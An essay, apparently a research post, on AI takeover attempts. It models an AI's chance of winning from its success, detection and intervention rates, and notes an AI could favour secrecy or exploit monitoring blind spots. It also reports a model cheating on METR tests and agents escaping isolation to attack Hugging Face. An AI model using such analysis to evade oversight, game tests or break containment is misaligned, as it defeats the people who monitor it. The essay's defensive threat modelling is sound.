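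The argument for early failures is weakest if AI ability jumps suddenly. titotal concedes that an AI that quickly went from harmless to world-destroying could win before any weaker system attacked, but considers this extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky considers it the likely outcome once an AI is capable enough to keep improving itself. Even if he is right, weaker AIs could attack and provide a warning before any system reached that point, unless the jump came early or the weaker AIs didn't try.

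Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the weaker systems would do anything alarming enough. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. This is a good reply to anyone who expects damage to grow in proportion to ability. It is less persuasive against titotal, who argues that early AIs would be dangerous because they misjudge their own abilities. His argument requires only that they visibly attempt an attack.

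### What people would learn from a failed attack

According to *The bullseye framework*, a failed attack could teach people to watch for the plan the AI had tried and lead them to put more money and effort into making AI safe. As evidence that people overreact to frightening new dangers, titotal cites the airport security that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, and nuclear power's decades of struggle after Chernobyl.

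Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the example of COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some experts had warned that laboratories were making viruses more dangerous and sometimes letting them escape. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic, but the possibility seemed a strong reason to ban the riskiest research. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that in August 2025 this research was continuing largely without restriction worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention that the United States responded to the September 2001 attacks by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to overthrow. They conclude that a shock tends to advance whatever policy has prepared supporters.

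*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay whose authors favour halting the development of more powerful general AI, describes what would make a warning effective. Among other things, it would have to come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly, and surprise people. People would also have to believe that AI caused it and turn against further AI development. A pandemic that somebody created with AI's help would probably not meet these last two conditions, because investigators might never establish where the virus came from, and governments might want more AI to help them fight it.

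A premature takeover attempt would do better on both. If people caught an AI trying to seize power, they would find it hard to blame an outside cause such as the weather, although the AI's developer might call the episode a malfunction. But an attempt that was easy to defeat might make little impression. titotal also worries about this, arguing that the first AI to attack would be the one that was worst at judging its chances. Its attack might be laughably bad, and people might then conclude that there was no threat and relax.

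titotal thinks this would be a problem only if there were few hostile AIs. If one attack followed another, each a little stronger, people would surely understand what was happening. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives a reason to doubt this. When a danger grows in small stages, people get used to each stage before the next arrives. The essay's examples include military drones, which have gone from a novelty to an ordinary part of war without any single moment that shocked the world. A series of feeble attacks, each slightly worse than the last, is exactly the pattern to which people adjust. A warning is probably more effective if it is large and sudden, but an attack of that kind is also more likely to succeed.

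Warnings could also come from events other than failed takeovers. titotal expects people to use AI to rob a bank or seize a small country well before any AI could conquer the world, because those goals are easier and more people have them. A friendly AI could also kill people by mistake. Such events would be alarming, but people might draw the wrong lesson from them. In a hypothetical example from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies respond to a terrorist's misuse of AI by saying that the real danger was bad people, and that the companies must hurry to build better defences.

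People might also act without waiting for an attack. *Warning shots* (2026) argues that politicians will take AI seriously once they realise that it threatens their own lives, just as governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. But the governments that recognised it first tried to build the weapons before their enemies did, so the comparison is only partly encouraging.

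If people respond to a failed attack with much closer supervision, the AIs that are still waiting will have to reconsider. titotal expects some of them to attack at once, in case the new measures expose them. The earlier example gives the same result. An AI that has waited three years at a yearly hazard of 0.1 has a 30 per cent chance of success if it acts now. If nothing changes, it should wait another seven years, which gives it about a 50 per cent chance of eventually winning. If a crackdown raises the hazard to 0.5, waiting any longer lowers its chance of success, so it should attack immediately. The crackdown makes people safer overall, because the AI's chance of winning falls from about 50 to 30 per cent, but it also brings the attack forward by seven years. Defenders would need to be ready before they announced the new measures.

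## Do many attempts favour the attacker or the defender?

If an AI can try again after failing, or other hostile AIs can try after it, people will face many attempts instead of one. Two well-known maxims imply opposite conclusions about whom that favours.

On 12 October 1984, a bomb planted by the Provisional IRA, an armed group that wanted to end British rule in Northern Ireland, exploded in the Brighton hotel where the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. Five people died, but she escaped unhurt. McIntyre (2024), in *The Iron Lady and the IRA*, quotes the statement that the IRA released later that day: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always". *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on whether friendly AI could protect people from hostile AI, similarly argues that defenders have to secure many weak points,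 while an attacker "needs only one success".

The opposite maxim comes from computer security. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), who worked for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, described an intrusion as a "kill chain" of seven stages, from choosing a target to achieving the intruder's goal. An intruder has to complete all seven, so defenders can defeat the attempt by blocking any one. Hutchins and his colleagues concluded that persistent attackers have "no inherent advantage". Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, made a similar point about detection. A defender who notices a single sign of an intruder can start to respond, and the further the intruder spreads, the more signs there are to notice.

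These maxims can both be true, because the IRA's is about the number of attempts and the kill chain's is about the number of steps within an attempt. If an attempt has ten steps and defenders have a 2.2 per cent chance of noticing each one, they will notice about 20 per cent of the attempts that go through all ten. That is much higher than their chance of noticing any single step, as the kill chain maxim implies, but the attacker still has about a four in five chance of going unnoticed on each attempt.

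The IRA's maxim also depends on the attacker always being able to try again and on one success being enough. The first condition was roughly true of the IRA. The man who planted the Brighton bomb went to prison, but the campaign continued, and in 1991 the IRA attacked Downing Street while the cabinet was meeting. But it never killed a prime minister, so being able to try again did not guarantee eventual success. The second condition was doubtful. The IRA expected Britain to leave Northern Ireland if Thatcher died, although McIntyre notes that earlier killings had only hardened her attitude. For an irreversible catastrophe, one success is enough by definition, so the dispute is about whether the attacker can keep trying.

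### Winning before the first capture

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give a formula for the chance that an AI succeeds before anyone catches it. They assume that its attempts are independent, and that developers respond to the first attempt they catch by withdrawing all their AI systems until they can show again that the systems are safe. The formula also uses the same odds for every attempt.

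Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that defenders catch it. Otherwise the attempt fails without anyone noticing, and the AI is back where it started. Its overall chance of winning, W, is therefore the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of an unnoticed failure followed by a later win:

W = s + (1 − s − c) × W

Solving for W gives

W = s / (s + c)

Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding (s) and a 20 per cent chance of being caught (c), and that either outcome settles the matter. The other 79 per cent of attempts change nothing, so the AI can try again. Since the AI wins only one in 21 of the attempts that settle the matter, its chance of winning is 4.8 per cent even if it can make unlimited attempts. After ten attempts its chance of having won is already 4.3 per cent, so persisting beyond that hardly helps.

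If captures don't prevent later attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is again 63 per cent, and the AI will almost certainly succeed if it can keep trying indefinitely. Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism was closer to this case, since a failed plot did not reduce the rate of later ones.

### What a capture achieves

Real responses usually fall between these extremes. A developer that withdraws its own AI can't withdraw a competitor's, or recall a model that people have already downloaded. Let q be the chance that a capture ends the whole series of attempts. If it doesn't, the AI, or another like it, tries again with the same odds. We can then replace c in the formula with q × c, because only that share of attempts leads to a capture that ends the series:

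W = s / (s + qc)

The table applies this to the same illustration.

| Chance that a capture ends the series (q) | Chance that the AI wins within 100 attempts | Chance that it ever wins | Average number of captures before the series ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1 |
| 50% | 9% | 9% | 2 |
| 10% | 32% | 33% | 7 |
| 0% | 63% | 100% | 20 |

The figures in the last two columns assume that the AI can make unlimited attempts. In the bottom row, defenders catch an average of 20 attempts before they lose. They detect attempts as well as the defenders in the top row do, but they do nothing useful with what they detect.

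In this formula, c measures detection and q measures intervention, the subjects of the sceptics' third and fourth premises. Halving either one raises the AI's chance of winning from 4.8 to 9 per cent, as does doubling s. A company that improves its monitoring but becomes half as willing to shut anything down may therefore gain nothing. An AI might also accept a lower chance of success on each attempt in return for secrecy, because a more cautious method that halves s but cuts c to a quarter raises its overall chance of winning.

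### Attempts at the same time

The formula assumes that defenders have time to act on one attempt before the next begins. Suppose an AI makes all 100 attempts at once and defenders catch about 20 of them. If the others finish before anyone understands the first alarm, the AI still has a 63 per cent chance of winning, even if defenders would have shut everything down the next day.

If the AI makes its attempts in groups of ten, and a complete shutdown follows any group in which defenders catch an attempt, the AI's chance of success is 11 per cent. The advantage of acting in parallel therefore depends on how many attempts can finish before defenders respond. Defenders who take a week to investigate may be quick enough to stop a series of laboratory experiments, but not a series of hour-long attacks on computers.

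In *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), Bejtlich argued that intruders generally cannot hide perfectly and forever, although they are harder to detect if they stay briefly and take little. He thought this was good for the defence because such intruders do less harm. That is reasonable for espionage, but a brief attack could do permanent damage if it disabled something essential or allowed an AI to copy itself beyond anyone's reach.

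An AI can copy software cheaply, and hundreds of AI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Parallel laboratory work, however, uses up scarce money and helpers. If spreading these over 100 projects cut each attempt's chance of success from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 9.5 per cent instead of 63. The IRA's maxim is therefore most convincing for attacks an AI can complete entirely on computers. Friction still limits how often it can try anything that requires physical work.

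### When attempts share a weakness

A hundred attempts that all rely on the same untested molecular design may be little more likely to succeed than one. The same applies to routes to power that share an obstacle. To benefit from repetition, an AI has to vary the part of the plan that is likely to fail, which may be the hardest part to vary.

Defenders can have a shared weakness too. Suppose they either catch 40 per cent of an AI's attempts or, because the AI exploits a blind spot in their monitoring, catch none. If the two cases are equally likely, they still catch 20 per cent on average, as before. But even if the first capture ends the series of attempts, the AI now has about a 33 per cent chance of winning within 100 attempts, compared with 4.8 per cent when c was 20 per cent in every case. Almost all the danger comes from the blind-spot case, because no capture ends the series.

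An average detection rate can therefore be misleading. A company that catches 20 per cent of its test attacks might be catching some of every kind, or nearly all of the easy kinds and none of the others. It needs to know which, because an AI that discovers a kind of attack that gets through will repeat it.

### Who learns more from failure

The odds may change from one attempt to the next, because both sides can learn. Hutchins and colleagues argue that repeated attempts put the attacker at a disadvantage, because defenders can study each one and recognise whatever reappears in the next. In March 2009 their team at Lockheed Martin detected an attempted intrusion and blocked a similar one the following day. Nearly three weeks later, the same attackers tried again using a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. The team stopped that attempt too, because it recognised other things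 the attackers had reused.

This is a good example of defenders learning, but the team is describing its own success, and we can't learn from its account how many intrusions it missed. The attackers were learning too. By the third attempt they had changed most of what the team could see, and relatively little connected that attempt to the first two. Hutchins and colleagues claim an advantage only for defenders who improve their defences faster than attackers change their methods.

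If defenders learn quickly, they may not need to shut everything down. Suppose no capture ends the series, but each one teaches defenders enough to halve the AI's chance of success on every later attempt. An initial chance of 1 per cent would fall to 0.5 per cent after one capture, 0.25 per cent after two, and so on. With unlimited attempts, the AI would be certain to win eventually if defenders learned nothing, but this learning cuts its chance of ever winning to about 9 per cent. That is roughly the same as if each capture had an even chance of ending the series.

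Learning by the AI has the opposite effect. Suppose the first capture does end all further attempts, but each unnoticed failure adds one percentage point to the AI's chance of success, giving it a 2 per cent chance on its second attempt and 3 per cent on its third. Its overall chance of success then rises from 4.8 to 16 per cent.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this problem. An AI that fails without being caught may have learned something about the controls, so its attempts are not fully independent. They suggest letting the AI practise before measuring its chance of success. In this illustration, an AI that had failed unnoticed five times would have a 6 per cent chance of succeeding on its next attempt. Putting 6 per cent into the original formula gives 23 per cent, which is safely above the true figure of 16 per cent.

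Attackers have more failures to learn from. An AI may know about all of its own failures, while defenders know only about those they catch, which is about one in five in the illustration. But the AI can learn from a failure only if it survives and remembers it. If each attempt comes from a separate copy that developers delete afterwards, the next copy may repeat the mistake. Defenders can also share what they learn with people the attacker has never met, although companies may prefer not to publicise their failures.

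Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers can learn much in this way. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the developers unfavourably with NASA. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable cause and changed the design, and six of the seven spacecraft they later sent to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. If the retraining only hid the behaviour, as Yudkowsky fears, it would reduce c instead of s.

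The comparison identifies a real weakness, but defenders need less understanding of the attacker than it implies. Lockheed Martin's team could block a method that intruders had used before without knowing who they were or how they thought. A laboratory supplier could similarly learn to refuse a type of suspicious order without knowing why an AI had placed it. The supplier would be less well prepared for an AI that never reused a method.

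### Failures that look like faults

A failed attempt should count towards c only if defenders recognise it as an attempt. If they record 20 per cent of attempts but mistake three-quarters of those for ordinary malfunctions, c is 5 per cent rather than 20. The AI's chance of winning then rises from 4.8 to 17 per cent, even if defenders respond perfectly to every attempt they recognise.

Engineers have made this kind of mistake even when nothing was trying to deceive them. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and officials had taken the safe return of those flights as evidence that the damage was acceptable. In an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that the damage should have been a warning, because the designers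 had not expected it and nobody fully understood it. He compared the officials' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* predicts that people will make the same mistake with AI. When nothing terrible follows a warning, they tend to conclude that the danger was exaggerated, especially if they have reasons to carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to AIs' attempts to escape. If so, q falls as the number of captures grows, and later captures protect people less than the first.

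The Challenger case doesn't show that people always respond this way. Once the danger was obvious, NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joints. NASA could do this because the accident left the organisation and most of its people intact, but an AI's first unmistakable success might not leave enough people and institutions intact to respond.

### First undetected success

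"First undetected success" means the first attempt to reach an irreversible result before anyone stops it. A long record of captures without a disaster can be evidence that such successes are rare, although people who fear them often say that it is no protection. Suppose, as before, that s is 1 per cent and c is 20 per cent, and that captures don't prevent further attempts. Defenders would have a 38 per cent chance of making 20 captures before the first success, so a record of 20 captures and no disasters would not be very reassuring. But they would have only about a 5 per cent chance of making 62, so a record that long would be fairly good evidence that successes were rarer than one for every 20 captures.

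That inference assumes that the next attempt will resemble the earlier ones, but there is good reason to expect the most dangerous attempt to differ. The AIs that defenders catch will tend to be less capable or less patient, including those that attack too early. Attempts that fail unnoticed are missing from the record. A more capable AI may have a higher s and a lower c than any system in the record, and we could not estimate either number from a thousand captures of weaker systems.

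Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He writes that we can't find out whether someone is trustworthy with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because a thief can tell which sum is worth stealing. Experiments on AIs too weak to kill everyone likewise take place under different conditions from the ones that matter. Yudkowsky also rejects the argument that most mistakes are recoverable, so people will have many chances. France could lose many soldiers and skirmishes in 1940 without losing the war, but when the German army broke through the Ardennes, France had no chance to rebuild its defences and try again.

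A commenter on the essay replied that its opponents already accept that there will be a first critical attempt, but think people can learn from less dangerous AIs beforehand. The commenter argued that the essay does not settle how much of this learning carries over, which is a quantitative question. This seems right. If a new AI has a 50 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of being caught on each attempt, and keeps trying until one or the other happens, it succeeds 71 per cent of the time. If lessons from weaker AIs halve its chance of success per attempt and double its chance of being caught, it succeeds 38 per cent of the time. In this example, the earlier captures prevent almost half of the disasters, but the remaining risk is still far from safe.

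A first undetected success may be possible but still unlikely. The fact that an attacker needs only one success is a reason to worry only if some attempt has a real chance of succeeding. With a one in a million chance per attempt, an AI that made 100 attempts without interference would have about a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. If the plan required something the AI could not obtain through narrow channels, no number of attempts would help. We may learn little from past failures about a much more capable system, but that isn't evidence that such a system would succeed. Anyone who expects it to succeed still has to argue that its abilities would be enough to overcome the friction.

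One of Yudkowsky's own examples also applies to an AI attacker. His essay describes the Mars Observer, a spacecraft that NASA had tested on Earth and whose physics it understood well. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, probably because fuel had leaked during the 11-month flight in a way that ground tests had not reproduced. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that people cannot expect to control a superintelligence at the first attempt. But an AI trying to take over the world would also be attempting something new, under conditions it could not fully rehearse, and with much less freedom than NASA to run tests. Where defenders notice failures and act on them, the AI may also get only one chance. Yudkowsky can answer that a superintelligence would be a far better engineer than anyone at NASA, but that answer relies on the AI's capability rather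 than the number of attempts it gets.

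## How far do current AI agents get through long chains?

How often steps fail can be measured, at least when an AI can carry them out on a computer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks, which it calls ranges. It then tells AI agents to take them over and records how far they get. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools and keeps working without waiting for a person.)

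### A 32-step simulated attack

One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the range, doing so in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

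The range had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off security alerts. The models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both of those OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

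Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the set-up made the test easier than AISI intended by giving the models a better starting position. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. Even so, the models got past the obstacles much sooner than their designers had expected.

### Small gains at each step

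If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model that finishes 30 per cent of the time would succeed at each step about 96.3 per cent of the time, since 0.963³² is about 0.3. A model that finishes 60 per cent of the time would succeed at each step about 98.4 per cent of the time. A gain of about two percentage points per step, which would be hard to notice at any single step, would therefore double the chance of completing the chain.

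The table extends this illustration to longer chains.

| Success at each step | 32 steps | 100 steps | 320 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.3% | 30% | 2% | under 0.001% |
| 98.4% | 60% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 37% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 73% |

A model that finishes The Last Ones most of the time would almost never complete a chain ten times as long. But the bottom row shows how quickly this protection against long plans could disappear if reliability improves. Sceptics who treat the fragility of a long plan as fixed are assuming that reliability will stay roughly where it is.

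Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. Part of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be luck.

The steps were probably not equally hard either. If they had been, the first version's seven unfinished attempts should have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but the reported average of 22 for all ten attempts implies that the unfinished ones got through about 18. With equally hard steps, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, should also have finished about one attempt in five, but it finished none of its ten. Both results suggest that a few later steps were much harder than the rest. If so, a model that learned to do those few steps could improve its results suddenly.

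The per-step figures also include retries. If a model's first idea failed, it could try others until it used up its computing budget, and AISI expected a bigger budget to improve results. The plan was therefore less fragile than a chain of 32 steps might suggest.

AISI's separate tests of single tasks give the sceptics some support. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, but even its later version was less reliable over the 32-step chain, which it failed to finish in four of ten attempts.

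### METR's time horizons

AISI's ranges cover only attacks on computer networks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a broader set of software tasks and measures their difficulty by how long people take to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

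To find an AI's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on each task six times and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and the AI is usually several times faster on those it completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new fault, so it somewhat resembles a plan whose steps depend on one another.

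METR's 2025 paper found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts its author's guess that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early that year, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had reached about five.

Time horizons are much shorter at an 80 per cent success rate than at 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The shorter figure is more useful for planning a long chain. If five independent tasks must all succeed, a model with a 50 per cent chance at each will complete them all 3 per cent of the time, and one with an 80 per cent chance will complete them all 33 per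 cent of the time.

### Does an AI fail at a constant rate?

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the gap. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggested that an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting in the minutes a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2<sup>−t/T</sup>

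where T is its 50 per cent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an AI that completes half of all one-day tasks will complete a quarter of all two-day tasks. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80 per cent horizon of 0.322 times T. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's paper, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, which implies 19 minutes at 80 per cent. METR's estimate was 15, and Ord thought this was close enough, given how noisy the data were.

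Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that AI agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. This closely resembles the sceptics' description of a fragile plan.

The constant-failure-rate hypothesis fits Opus 4.5 much worse. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* lists the model's 50 per cent horizon on METR's older set of tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon on those tasks was 27 minutes, whereas a constant failure rate implies about 93 minutes. Extrapolating from 27 minutes at a constant rate would give Opus 4.5 only a 9 per cent chance of completing a task of 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 50 per cent.

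By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who allowed the failure rate to change during a task. Hamilton's formula can be written as

S(t) = 2<sup>−(t/T)<sup>k</sup></sup>

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that AI agents probably don't fail at a constant rate. They do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than his original hypothesis predicted.

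The table compares both formulas with METR's estimates for three models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate | 80% horizon if k = 0.6 | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 9 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 21 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 44 min | 27 min |

Hamilton's formula comes closer for the two newer models, but still overestimates the time for Opus 4.5. A lower k, nearer the human value, would explain Opus 4.5's result. Ord had expected Hamilton to find a lower k, and was "pretty puzzled" when the estimate was similar to those for other AI models. He suspected there was too little data on any single model.

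METR's own corrections cannot explain the mismatch. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. If Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon fell by the full 20 per cent, a constant failure rate would still imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 74 minutes.

The choice of formula greatly changes the predicted chance of success on long tasks. For a task ten times as long as a model's 50 per cent horizon, a constant failure rate gives about a 0.1 per cent chance of success, while a k of 0.6 gives about 6 per cent. Neither forecast is reliable, because METR has few tasks that long to check it against. But a sceptic who assumes that the failure rate on short tasks holds throughout a long one may be far too confident that the long one will fail.

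### Hard tasks and long tasks

An AI's failure rate may fall over the course of a task because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. The AI soon fails at the hard ones, so those it is still working on after several hours are mostly tasks that suit it. The rate could therefore fall even if the AI gets no more careful as it goes along. Ord mentioned this possibility in his first essay.

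METR's results for GPT-5 show how much its reliability can differ between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50 per cent horizon falls within that range, but only the mixed tasks had anything close to even odds.

Suppose that 16 per cent of the tasks were impossible for Opus 4.5, whatever their length, and that it failed at a constant rate on the rest. With a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, its 80 per cent horizon would then be 27 minutes, as METR estimated. Many other mixtures would fit equally well, and some of the impossible tasks might merely be faulty. But the example shows that the failure rate could still be constant within each task, even though the mismatch rules out a single constant rate for all tasks.

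This limits how much an AI gains from trying again. If GPT-5 has an even chance on the mixed third of tasks, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50 to 58 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if it had an even chance on every task. Further attempts could not raise the rate above two-thirds, although a later model may find the remaining tasks easy.

### Measurement falls behind

METR's measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. The task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described this set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were succeeding at almost everything in it. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable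 with those tasks.

In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the test to discover the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. Counting those runs as failures makes sense if the aim is to measure honest work. A hostile AI would have no reason to avoid such shortcuts, but most of them would be useless outside a test, where there is no hidden answer to find.

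METR published its latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving rapidly on work that a computer could check, but did worse on work that required judgement. In one test, they had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

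Records of everyday work at OpenAI show a similar weakness. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run them.

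These figures put the 50 per cent horizon for such work at no more than a few hours, far below METR's measurements on cleaner tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam emphasised this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research and that the gap is growing. His case about the current level of ability is good, and it helps the sceptics, because a plan to take over the world would be much messier than a programming test. But OpenAI's agents had completed only 23 and 13 per cent of the same two groups of tasks in March, so their success rates had at least doubled within a year.

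The OpenAI figures also provide a rough check on Ord's original hypothesis that agents fail at a constant rate. If they did, doubling a task's length should have cut their success rate from 46 to about 21 per cent, but the rate fell only to 35 per cent. However, OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and may give the agents long tasks only when those tasks look suitable.

### Steps that an AI cannot undo

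Mistakes are unusually easy to fix in software. A program that doesn't work often produces an error message within seconds, and the AI can change it and run it again with almost no effort. But an AI that frightens off a supplier cannot undo the conversation, and one that ruins a cell culture may lose weeks. The trial with laboratory novices suggested that scores on written tests can be poor predictors of physical results. Even within software, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when an automatic test scored it.

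A high success rate on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an AI could manage helpers or run a laboratory. It is better evidence about the parts of a plan done entirely on computers, such as breaking into a network or earning money online. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks skill in cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. That progress could also be improving an AI's odds of success at many other steps at the same time.

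None of these tests measures how well an AI avoids detection. Suppose defenders of The Last Ones had a 5 per cent chance of detecting and stopping the AI at each step, independently of how well it was doing. A model that finished 60 per cent of the time without defenders would then finish about 12 per cent of the time. A real security team might stop the AI more often than that, because a model that loses nothing by setting off alerts has no reason to avoid them. But a model that tried to avoid them might set off far fewer.

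Zero Energy was a little more realistic because its computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was there to respond to an alarm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results provide no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team". He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, whose owners may not have such a team.

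## Did defenders notice and act in the incidents of 2026?

AISI's ranges had no defenders. But several times in 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems, or tried to, although no person had told them to attack those organisations. These incidents are the best evidence so far on the sceptics' third and fourth premises, that defenders notice the steps of a plan and that they act in time.

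### The attack on Hugging Face

On 11 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks, and had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate anyway, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. (Two of these investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.)

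Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. A system that uses AI to sort security alerts flagged it, and staff had cut off the agents' access by 13 July, about two and a half days after the agents got in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI system. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was running the system. OpenAI identified itself as the operator five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

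In the story of Sable, people blame human hackers for an AI's cyberattacks. Kraus had doubted that this would happen, and Hugging Face did recognise within days that an AI was involved. But it still described an attacker using the AI, when nobody had directed the AI.

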